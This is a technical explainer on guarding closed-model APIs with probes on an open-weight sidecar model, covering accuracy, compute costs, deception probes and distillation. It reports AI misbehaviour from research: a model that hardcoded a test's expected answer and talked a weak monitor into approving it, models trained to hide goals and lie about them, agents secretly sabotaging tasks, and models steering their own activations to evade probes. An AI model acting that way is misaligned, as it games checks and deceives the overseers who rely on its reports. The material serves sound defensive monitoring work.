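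The type of classifier may also have affected the results. A decision tree splits the data on one number at a time. This works well with SAE features, which are supposed to represent one concept each, but badly with raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many entries. Goodfire used tree-based methods for both its SAE and its activation probes. But it also tried logistic regression, which doesn't have this problem, and attention probes on the raw activations, which generalised better than its other raw-activation probes but still did worse than the SAE probe.

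Later research hasn't settled the dispute. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, notes that the choice of baseline affects the result. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, SAE features pooled over many tokens looked better until the researchers compared them with attention probes on raw activations. The survey warns against attributing all the disagreements to pooling, since the studies also differ in their features and classifiers.

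*GateWatch* (2026) builds small logical rules from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, such as flagging a text when one feature is active and another isn't. One rule reached 95.49% accuracy, compared with 89.44% for a probe on an SAE with about 16,000 features. The best probe on raw activations was more accurate than both, but it didn't produce a readable rule. In image models, however, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features generalised to new kinds of data better than raw activations did.

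Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests this by training on some pairs of concepts and holding out another pair. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Both methods failed on the held-out pair. A privacy guard would have an equivalent gap if its training data included phone numbers in English chats and in Japanese forms, but none in Japanese chats.

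A developer should probably start with raw activations, because they don't require training an SAE. If the probe does well on synthetic data but badly on real messages, an SAE is worth trying, especially for a language the sidecar handles poorly. The SAE's features may also help the developer notice when a probe relies on an irrelevant clue. Goodfire says the features its probe used were easy to interpret, but it hasn't published those results.

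### High-stakes conversations and the million-fold saving

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes can do about as well as medium-sized language models using roughly one millionth of the compute. That figure doesn't apply to a sidecar, an open-weight model run beside the closed one.

The team wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to generate about 8,000 training examples in four languages. They removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify too easily, then trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

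McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations involving tool use. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. They conclude that neither could work as a standalone guard when false alarms directly affect users.

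The ranking of probe designs also differs from Google's. Attention, softmax (which gives high-scoring tokens more weight) and mean probes did best, while the max of rolling means did worse on most datasets. This is probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its overall content, while an attack can be a short passage in a long document. A sidecar that judges the stakes should therefore process the whole conversation, not 128-token chunks.

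#### What the saving assumes

McKenzie and colleagues count only the probe's own operations. They explicitly assume that Llama 3.3 70B is already answering the user, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. Under that assumption, an attention probe needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token, while a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion, nearly a million times as many.

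A customer of a closed API doesn't have these activations, so to use the same probe they would have to run Llama 3.3 70B up to layer 31, which takes about 31/80 of the model's 140 billion operations per token. The table shows how this changes the comparison. The last column is a calculation from the paper's compute formulas.

| Guard | Operations per token if the activations already exist | Operations per token as a sidecar or separate classifier |
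|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B, layer 31 | 16,384 | 54 billion |
| Attention probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 8,192 | up to 16 billion |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | – | 16 billion |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B | – | 2 billion |

If the 70B model runs beside the closed model only to supply activations for a probe, the probe loses its million-fold compute saving. It then needs more than three times as much compute as the fine-tuned 8B classifier, which is about as accurate. A probe on the 8B model needs at most as much compute as fine-tuning and running that model, and less if the forward pass stops early.

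The accuracy results carry over to an open-weight model running beside a closed one. The test conversations came from outside datasets, so the probed model was also processing text it hadn't written.

In the study, adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they beat the prompted 70B model. A deployer should therefore label a few dozen of its own exchanges, including misleading cases, before paying for a larger sidecar. The study's attention probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency", and humour sometimes lowered the same probe's scores for high-stakes requests.

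### What a sidecar costs to run

The figures in this part are arithmetic, not measurements. At two operations per weight for each token, a sidecar with 8 billion weights that processes one million exchanges of 1,500 tokens each needs

2 × 8×10⁹ × 1,500 × 10⁶ = 2.4×10¹⁹ operations

A GPU that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second would take 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours, to process a million exchanges. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $50. The attention calculations, which grow with the length of the text, would add about 2.5%, according to McKenzie and colleagues' formula.

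Stopping after layer 12 of 32, as Goodfire does, takes roughly three eighths of the compute of a full pass, or about six GPU-hours, and lets the deployer leave the later layers out of GPU memory. The SAE adds 2 × 4,096 × 32,768, or about 268 million, operations per token, or another 17 minutes for the whole job. Because the chunks overlap by 32 tokens, the sidecar processes about a third of the text twice, which raises the total to between eight and nine GPU-hours.

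Actual speeds may be lower. Narendra's timings imply about 1.8×10¹⁴ operations a second for an A100 processing one text at a time. At that speed, the full 8-billion-weight model would take about 37 hours. Newer GPUs are faster. Processing texts in batches uses a GPU more efficiently, but waiting to fill each batch adds delay.

For a live guard, peak traffic matters more than the total. One million exchanges spread evenly over a day would keep a GPU busy about 70% of the time, but real traffic is uneven, and the deployer would need a second GPU for busy hours or breakdowns. A product with 10,000 exchanges a day needs only about ten minutes of GPU time, but the deployer may have to pay for the GPU all day. A moderation API or a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor might then be cheaper.

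The extra compute also affects the design of a cascade because a sidecar, unlike an in-model probe, can take more compute than the second stage. If the sidecar and a second-stage text classifier each have 8 billion weights, running the sidecar up to layer 12 and escalating 5% of traffic takes 37.5% + 5% = 42.5% of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. This is still a useful saving, but an in-model probe would reduce compute roughly twentyfold.

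### Choosing the sidecar model

#### Size

Probes on a larger open-weight model are usually more accurate, but the improvement may not justify the cost. McKenzie and colleagues trained attention probes on three models and got a mean AUROC of 0.887 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.913 with Gemma 3 27B and 0.916 with Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B model is about two and a half times as expensive to run as the 27B model, but its mean AUROC was only 0.003 higher. The models come from two families, so size may not explain all of the differences.

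Much smaller models can be enough for easier tasks. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, cut models off at a middle layer and trained a simple classifier on the activations. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has about a sixteenth as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, they reached an F1 score of 0.95 on unsafe content and 0.98 on prompt injection. Their classifiers beat a prompted GPT-4o on both tasks with fewer than 100 training examples.

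The result on unsafe content is weaker than it looks, because all the unsafe examples came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, which contained ordinary chats. The classifier might have learned to tell the two datasets apart by their style. The prompt injection result is more convincing because its examples came from a single dataset.

Probes on a bigger model aren't necessarily more robust either. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Changes in writing style hurt the probes more on larger models, and reduced accuracy on the 27B model to chance. The paper attributes this mostly to the training data, and adding examples in varied styles made the probes more robust. A deployer would therefore do well to vary the style of its training examples before moving to a bigger sidecar model.

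#### General models and guard models

The open-weight model can be one already fine-tuned as a guard. Narendra attached probes to such models and compared the probes with the guards' own verdicts. The probes were more accurate in seven of eight tests, and their accuracy averaged 16.4 percentage points higher across all eight.

Most of the improvement came from indirect attacks, which hide instructions in a document, email or tool result. ShieldGemma did no better than guessing on these, while a probe on the same model was 91% accurate. The probes had an advantage because they were trained for this task, whereas the guards were trained mainly on harmful requests from users. The harmless examples may also have helped the probes, because apart from a collection of emails, they were mostly ordinary user requests. A probe could therefore do well partly by recognising the format of a document or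 tool result.

For attacks in the user's own message, the probes averaged 81.3% accuracy and the guards 77.5%. This gap more realistically indicates what a probe adds to a guard that already knows the task. Narendra didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe. They could be a particular problem for a sidecar, because they can download the same model and experiment on it without the deployer noticing.

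Some developers may be able to start from existing probes. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for 29 open-weight models, with software for running them in vLLM and SGLang. The probes are designed to run inside the served model and score the user's intent, the safety of the response and the risk of hallucination as it generates text. A developer could run one of these models beside its closed model and try the intent and safety scores, but would need to test them on the closed model's text.

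#### Model family

Two models of the same size can differ in what a probe can detect. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) tested whether a linear probe can predict a model's next-token errors. Much of what such a probe picks up is the model's confidence, which is already visible in the output probabilities. Carmichael therefore measured how well the probe's score tracked the size of the error after controlling for confidence and the overall size of the activations. A result of 0 means the probe adds nothing, and Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as too weak to count.

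Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.286, but Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.091 and 0.093. Mistral 7B scored 0.313, although it has the same number of layers and the same activation width as Llama 3.1 8B. Trying other layers and more complex probes didn't restore the signal in Llama 3.2 3B.

To find the cause, Carmichael studied Pythia, a set of models trained in nearly the same way on the same text. The signal was weak in the models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (units that combine information from different tokens) and stronger in the others. In a 1.4-billion-weight model with this design, the signal was present early in training and later disappeared. But no other Pythia model had either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effect of layer count can't be separated from that of head count. Carmichael also found the pattern in the same small group of models used to test it, so the statistical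 evidence is weaker than it appears.

These results shouldn't rule out Llama as a sidecar for detecting harmful or private text. They concern a model's errors in its own predictions, whereas a sidecar guard usually has to recognise the content of text it didn't write. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on Carmichael's measure, but Goodfire got its 96% F1 score with the same model. The next section covers the separate question of whether a sidecar can reveal anything about the closed model's own errors.

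The practical differences were also small. When Carmichael's probes flagged 20% of tokens, they caught 14.5% of the Mistral 7B errors that a confidence check had missed, compared with 12.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. These results support comparing sidecars from two or three families on the deployer's own data rather than choosing by family alone.

### When many probes beat several classifiers

Once a sidecar is running, each extra probe adds almost no computation. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,097 parameters and needs about 8,000 operations per token, while the sidecar needs billions. Goodfire points out that a developer can add a probe without changing the existing ones. Retraining a fine-tuned classifier to detect something new can make it worse at its old tasks, and adding a separate classifier means running another model on all the traffic.

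*GateWatch*'s software runs many rules at once in vLLM and calculates only the SAE features that at least one rule uses. Because each rule is small, the deployer can check dozens of policies in parallel.

The number of policies needed to justify a sidecar depends on the size of the classifiers it would replace. The smallest model that Sawtell and colleagues tested, a version of DeBERTa, has 184 million weights and needs roughly 0.37 billion operations per token. Goodfire's sidecar needs about 6.3 billion, including the SAE, so a deployer could run about 17 separate DeBERTa classifiers with the same computation. If each policy needed a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights, the sidecar would use less computation than a single one of those models.

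Besides computation, seventeen classifiers require seventeen training sets, test procedures and updates. Probes must be tested too, but they usually need fewer training examples and take seconds or minutes to train. A bank whose compliance rules change every month might therefore prefer a sidecar with five probes to five fine-tuned models, even if the sidecar costs more in GPU time.

A fine-tuned classifier makes more sense for one or two stable policies with plenty of labelled data. Rakuten's original task fits this description fairly well, except that it lacked real training data, and DeBERTa did at least as well as the probe on it. One fine-tuned classifier can also cover several categories if the deployer knows them all in advance. A deployer that already has a good sidecar probe may be able to train a smaller text classifier to reproduce the probe's scores, then switch the sidecar off.

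If the sidecar misinterprets a rare language or an unusual encoding, every probe attached to it may fail on the same message. Classifiers built on different models are less likely to fail together, so for the most dangerous kinds of misuse it may be worth running a separate classifier beside the sidecar, even when a probe performs well enough in tests.

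## What another model's activations can show about a closed model

A sidecar can show directly what a text contains. But its weights differ from the served model's, so it gives only indirect evidence about what the served model is computing, such as whether the served model internally represents its own answer as false.

| What the guard has to detect | What determines the answer | What a sidecar can offer |
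|---|---|---|
| A request for weapon instructions | The text | Direct evidence, if the sidecar understands the text |
| A reply that contradicts an earlier tool result | The text | Direct evidence, if the sidecar understands the text |
| A false claim about the world | The text and the facts | Direct evidence, if the sidecar has learned the facts |
| A claim that the served model represents as false | The text and the served model's weights | Indirect evidence |
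| The reason an agent took an action | The text, the served model's weights and any hidden reasoning | Indirect evidence |

### Why a sidecar adds no information

Let x be the text that the deployer can see. The sidecar's weights are fixed, so its activations a are a function of the text:

a = f(x)

The activations therefore can't contain anything about the exchange that isn't already in x. If Y is the property the guard is looking for, then

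I(Y; a) ≤ I(Y; x)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality that Alain and Bengio cited for image classifiers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies it to language models. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), the two sides are equal under mild conditions, so a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a task as the original sentence.

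A sidecar seems pointless when judged by mutual information because that measure assumes a reader who can decode anything, which a linear probe can't. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead measures usable information, which depends on what a limited set of classifiers can extract. A linear classifier that only counts words would struggle to tell a threat from a film review that quotes one. The same kind of classifier may do it easily when given a sidecar's activations, which hold the same information in a more usable form.

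Hewitt and colleagues measure what a representation adds to a baseline, instead of comparing the two separately. A deployer could also use this method to check whether a sidecar is worth running, by training one classifier on the score from its existing text filter and another on that score plus the sidecar's activations. If the second classifier makes no fewer errors on new data, the sidecar adds nothing useful.

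#### Facts about the closed model

The served model's activations t depend on its own weights θ as well as on the text:

t = g(x, θ)

Suppose a developer trains one of two closed models to have a hidden goal, and both reply "No" when a user asks whether they have one. The visible text is the same, so the sidecar produces the same activations for both exchanges, and any probe on it gives them the same score. The served models' activations can differ because θ differs.

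Someone who had θ could compute t from the text. An API customer doesn't have θ, and running another model doesn't provide it.

Labelled examples can provide a little of the missing information. A deployer can record which questions the closed model gets wrong and train a sidecar probe to predict errors on similar questions. The probe might learn that the closed model often makes mistakes when converting drug doses. Because it predicts from past behaviour, the probe can fail on an unusual question or when the provider changes the model.

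The sidecar receives none of the text that the deployer can't see. Hidden reasoning tokens, for example, affect the served model's activations, so g has an input that f lacks.

### Models that agree on answers but not on reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski and colleagues measured how well one model can stand in for another. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models whose sizes they give have between 0.5 billion and 70 billion weights. The main test used 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ, a reading comprehension dataset.

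For each question, the team recorded the log-odds, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. This shows which sentences the answer depended on. For open models, they also compared internal computations, including attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

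The measure of agreement is r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to another's explains. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models.

| What the team compared | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | All eleven | 0.718 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | All eleven | 0.451 |
| Effect of removing a word | All eleven | 0.168 |
| Average attention | Open models | 0.904 |
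| Size of the change in activations when a sentence is removed | Open models | 0.843 |
| Alignment of that change with the yes/no direction | Open models | 0.201 |

Agreement between models was fairly high on the answer but much lower on which sentences supported it. For pairs of one open and one closed model, median agreement was 0.669 for answers and 0.404 for the effect of removing a sentence. Repeated measurements on the same model gave an r² of at least 0.913, so measurement noise doesn't explain the low agreement.

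However, some of the agreement on answers is trivial, because any two models that can distinguish "yes" questions from "no" questions will have correlated log-odds. When Chlenski and colleagues considered only questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for sentence effects. For "no" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, sentence effects agreed more closely than log-odds did. The study is therefore good evidence that sentence effects often differ between models, but weaker evidence that log-odds agree much more closely.

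#### The access–validity inversion

The most consistent internal measurements were poor guides to what determined the answer. Average attention in one model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how much each sentence affected another model's answer. Removing sentences measures those effects directly and needs only an API that returns log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access–validity inversion because the signals that required white-box access revealed less about causes than a black-box test did.

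The geometry explains how models can look so similar inside and still disagree. Let Δz be the change in a model's last-layer activations when someone removes a sentence, and let v be the direction u_yes − u_no that separates the two answers. The change in log-odds is

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

If ‖Δz‖ is 5 and ‖v‖ is 2 in both models, but the cosine is 0.3 in the first and −0.1 in the second, then Δℓ is 3 in the first and −1 in the second. The sentence supported "yes" in the first model and "no" in the second, even though the activations moved equally far in both.

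The study shows the risk of using a sidecar to explain the closed model. The sidecar's probe may respond mainly to one paragraph of a document while the closed model's reply depends on another. The study tested reading comprehension and didn't train any safety probes, so it doesn't show that sidecars are bad at recognising harmful text.

A sidecar's explanation can still often be right. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to guess which sentence of a passage had most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen picked the right one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answers didn't help identify the prompts where those answers were reliable.

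A deployer who wants to know why a closed model gave an answer should therefore run the removal test on that model, if its API returns log-probabilities. The deployer could use the sidecar to choose which sentences to remove first.

### When the served model understands more than the sidecar

A sidecar can detect harmful content only if its activations represent that content in a usable form. The sidecar is usually much smaller than the closed model, so the closed model may correctly process some messages that the sidecar can't. An attacker could look for such messages.

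Several studies suggest that very small models are a poor choice for difficult judgements. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Probes on models with 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, while those on models with more than 7 billion were 70–80% accurate. Probes on reasoning versions of the larger models exceeded 90%. In Chlenski and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 0.5B's answers agreed poorly with those of every other model, even though its attention patterns resembled those of the larger Qwen models. A deployer therefore can't assume that a small model understands a text just because it attends to the same words as a larger one.

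Boxo and colleagues tested each probe on arguments from the model it was attached to, so their results don't isolate the effect of the model's understanding. A small model may also write less convincing lies or represent them less clearly. The high-stakes study by McKenzie and colleagues is a better guide to sidecars, because every model processed the same outside conversations. In that study, a probe on a 70-billion-weight Llama model was only modestly better than one on an 8-billion-weight model.

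*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives an example of a weak monitor failing. A model wrote a function that always returned the one answer its test expected, then defended this as good practice. Llama 3.1 8B, the monitor, approved the code even though its instructions warned about this trick. The example shows that a stronger model's persuasive explanation can mislead a smaller model. Llama gave its verdict in response to a prompt, and a probe on the same model can be much more accurate than prompting, as Goodfire found when detecting personal data.

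Limited evidence suggests that probes can work across languages. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to train a probe on English lies about capital cities. The probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. These languages are widely used and the facts are simple, so the result is little evidence of how well a probe would work on a rare language, advanced chemistry or encoded text.

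A deployer has to measure the gap for its own product. It could collect harmful and harmless examples that the closed model handles competently, group them by language and subject, and calculate the sidecar probe's error rates in each group. If the probe misses many attacks in a group, the deployer needs a larger sidecar or a separate text classifier for that group.

### Deception as the hard case

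Whether a model's statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, as well as on what it writes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls a falsehood contextual if the conversation reveals it, as when an agent claims that its tests passed just after a tool reported that they failed. Other falsehoods are introspective, such as a model's false denial that it has a hidden goal, and recognising them requires knowledge of the particular model.

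A sidecar can detect contextual falsehoods because its input contains the evidence, but it has no such evidence for introspective ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. Both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. A probe on the models' own activations separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. A sidecar can't separate them if their wording is the same.

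The deployer might still find evidence in the model's other outputs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate a sentence into French, it chose feminine word forms. A text classifier or sidecar that examined many conversations might detect this pattern, although the denial itself contains no evidence that it is false.

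#### Probes on a model's own lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential deception probe in 2025. They trained it by putting the same factual statements after instructions to be honest and after instructions to be deceptive, then fitting a linear probe to the difference in activations. At run time, the probe averages its scores over the model's answer. The original paper reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues retested the probe and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

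It isn't clear that such probes detect lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains similar probes on Gemma 2 9B and concludes that they detect intent rather than particular content. But *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that its probe gave the same scores when the model lied as when it was told to deceive but answered correctly. The training method can't distinguish an intention to deceive from an instruction to deceive, because the two always occur together. To the extent that a probe detects the instruction, a sidecar that processes the same prompt might detect it just as well, but neither would show whether the model had lied.

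Lies that come from training are harder to detect than lies that come from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't depend on the model's written reasoning. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Input | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
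| Probe on a "did you lie?" question | Activations at the yes/no reply | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated yes/no questions | Log-probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. The comparison favours this model because the team kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Customers also can't use this method on most closed models, because they can't see the reasoning.

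Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of these model organisms and one of their own, using far more training data and a probe that combines many layers and tokens. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which partly explains the difference, but Cooney and colleagues' best probes had an AUROC of only 0.75, so the improvement is probably real. The new probe still needs access to the lying model's activations.

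#### Training on another model's transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, almost all written by models other than the one they were probing. The probed model was therefore mostly processing text it had not written, as a sidecar does. Most labels concerned contextual falsehoods. This is indirect evidence that a sidecar could learn to recognise such falsehoods in a closed model's replies, and a deployer could test this with the published dataset.

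In the tests of introspective falsehoods, however, each probe again read the activations of the model that had produced the answer. The probes' success shows that training examples can carry over from one model to another, but not that one model's activations reveal another's hidden beliefs. Nyoma's probe has the same limitation. It worked after moving between model families, but each model was processing its own lies.

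Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with outside monitors at detecting sabotage by agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing the one a user had given them. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, against 0.977 for the best language model reading the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a practical threshold. With a false positive rate of 1%, one probe on a large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than an outside monitor, Kimi K3.

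Some of the gap may exist because the monitors didn't get the agent's system prompt, which can influence the agent's activations. A deployer writes its own system prompt and can give it to the sidecar. Kimi K3 was also prompted for its verdicts, and a trained probe on the same model might have done better, so the comparison probably overstates how much performance a good sidecar would lose on this task.

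#### How much the text alone reveals

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors for four open models and gave the detectors increasing access to those models. With only the text, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Adding activations from one layer near the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and further layers added little. Training on 100 examples with activations gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.92) than training on 3,000 examples without them (0.90).

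These figures also understate what a sidecar could do. The text version of the detector used compressed word counts, which are much less informative than another model's activations. It also didn't receive the system prompt, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the activations may partly reflect the prompt's instruction to lie.

Detectors with access to activations still did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most training data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, in which a model chose a different answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Adding training examples often made the results on new kinds slightly worse, probably because the detectors became more specialised.

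Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that some models can partly control their own activations when instructed to. This is another weakness of in-model probes. A sidecar partly avoids it because the served model has no direct control over the sidecar's activations.

#### Questioning the closed model itself

A customer who suspects that a closed model is lying can get more direct evidence by questioning that model than by running another one. If the API returns log-probabilities, the customer can add "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation and score the reply with the yes/no method described earlier, treating "No" as the answer that indicates a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this kind of score as a baseline on their eight model organisms, where its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their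 probe. The probe was better at catching sabotage, but the result is encouraging for customers without access to activations. They would still need known lies and honest answers from the same model to choose a threshold.

A customer with a text-only API can ask the original question again in a new conversation, without whatever might have pushed the model towards a false answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this approach to establish what a model believed. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If a model consistently answers B in neutral conditions but gives a particular user the answer C, the contradiction is evidence about that model's own behaviour.

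Making ten extra calls for every exchange would be too expensive, but it would be reasonable for an audit or a sample of important answers. The test works best for questions with short, definite answers. It would miss a model that gives the same false answer in every conversation, as a model trained to hide a goal might.

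## Distilling a probe into a text classifier

Distillation lets the deployer switch off the sidecar once its probe (the teacher) has scored enough text to train a text classifier (the student). Otherwise, the sidecar has to process every exchange for as long as the deployer uses the guard.

The student needs no activations, so it can run in front of any API. It can also be small enough to run without a GPU. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) distills a text-based guard model into students that mostly take less than 30 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop processor. A company could run such a classifier on a cheap server, or on a user's device so that private text never leaves it.

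A live probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute to run, but this matters less in distillation because the teacher scores each training example only once. By the earlier estimate, an 8-billion-weight sidecar could score a million exchanges for about $50, and a much more expensive teacher might still be affordable. A probe is therefore worth distilling only if its scores are more accurate than the other labels the deployer could get, or if it can label text for which there are no good labels.

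### The procedure

The deployer starts by gathering unlabelled exchanges that match its own traffic in language, length and format. Real traffic alone contains too few attacks. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 contains only about ten. The deployer has to add recorded attacks, synthetic requests, and harmless requests that sound alarming. It should also set aside a test set before the probe scores anything.

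Harmful examples will usually still be a minority. In the corpus that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, about 68% of prompts were safe and only about 1,300 of 97,000 concerned self-harm. They gave the harmful examples in each category extra weight in the loss:

weight = √(examples outside the category / examples in it), up to a maximum of 12

For self-harm, this is about √74, or 8.6. Without the extra weight, one small student caught 26% of harmful prompts instead of 49%. The extra weight was the only training choice tested that had a clear effect.

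#### Calibrating the scores

The deployer runs the exchanges through the sidecar and records the probe's score for each. A score of 0.9 should mean that about 90% of such exchanges are harmful, but a probe's raw scores often don't work this way on new data. The deployer can correct them with

p = sigmoid(a·z + c)

where z is the probe's score before the sigmoid. It fits a and c to a few hundred exchanges that people have labelled. If a = 0.5 and c = −1, an exchange with z = 4 has a raw score of 0.98 and a calibrated score of 0.73. As long as a is positive, calibration doesn't change how the probe ranks exchanges. It does change the targets that the student learns to match.

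#### The loss

The student reads only the text and outputs a score q. Training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −[p·log q + (1−p)·log(1−q)]

This is binary cross-entropy with the teacher's score p in place of a label of 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher's score is 0.8. With natural logarithms, a student score of 0.6 gives

−[0.8 × (−0.511) + 0.2 × (−0.916)] = 0.592

and a student score of 0.8 gives

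−[0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609)] = 0.500

The table adds a more confident student and compares these losses with those for an ordinary "harmful" label.

| Student's score | Loss when the teacher's score is 0.8 | Loss when the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.511 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.051 |

With the teacher's score as the target, the loss is lowest when the student matches that score, and it rises if the student is more confident than the teacher. The minimum is 0.500 instead of 0 because the teacher is uncertain. With the label as the target, the loss keeps falling as the student's score approaches 1.

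A deployer that has labels for some of the text can train on both those labels and the teacher's scores. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) trains a detector of reasoning errors on a weighted mixture of the two. It also divides each score's z by a temperature before applying the sigmoid, which spreads out scores close to 0 or 1. With a temperature of 2, scores of 0.98 and 0.998 become about 0.88 and 0.96. The student in that study takes activations as input, but the same loss would work for a text classifier.

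#### Hard cases and human labels

Most traffic scores near 0, so the student's first training set has few difficult examples. The deployer can run the probe on more unlabelled text and add the exchanges that score between, say, 0.3 and 0.7.

People should then label exchanges on which the student and the probe disagree. If the probe was right, the student probably needs more examples of that kind. If the student was right, the human label replaces the probe's score. This check misses mistakes that both make, so people should also label a random sample and some cases where another source contradicts the probe.

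Checking a teacher's labels against other sources can expose its errors. In the CPU recipe, the teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, had marked some prompts as safe even though they came from two collections of purely harmful requests. The team relabelled about 150 of these and dropped 90. It also added a missing category to 1,711 examples containing personal information. These corrections had no clear effect on the students' results, perhaps because they changed only about 2% of the data.

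Labels for whole texts can also correct errors in labels for individual tokens. *NExT-Guard* (2026) marks a token as unsafe only if a relevant sparse autoencoder feature is active on it and the whole text is labeled unsafe. This rule removes every false alarm on texts labeled safe, so a deployer could use it to train a student that marks harmful passages.

#### Testing the student

The test set needs labels that don't come from the teacher probe. Otherwise, the test measures how well the student imitates the probe, and a student that copies every mistake gets a perfect score. So da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested their students on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from the original benchmarks. They also removed exact copies of test prompts from the training data.

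Once the student is final, the deployer can also run the probe on the test set. If the probe catches an attack that the student misses, distillation has lost the ability to detect it. If both miss it, a larger student trained on the same scores is unlikely to help.

### Soft labels and hard labels

A probability used as a training target is a soft label, while a plain 0 or 1 is a hard label. Soft labels seem to contain more information, but with enough data the two can lead to the same result. Suppose a training set has 1,000 very similar exchanges, and people have labelled 800 harmful and 200 harmless. If the student gives them all the score q, its average loss is

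−[0.8·log q + 0.2·log(1−q)]

This equals the loss for a soft label of 0.8. With a soft label, the student can learn from one example what it would otherwise have to learn from many.

This may explain why the two kinds of label worked about equally well when Anthropic distilled a text classifier into a probe for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe needed only about a quarter of the dataset, so it probably had enough examples to learn from either kind. The hard labels may also have been unusually reliable, because the process generated each request to be either harmful or harmless.

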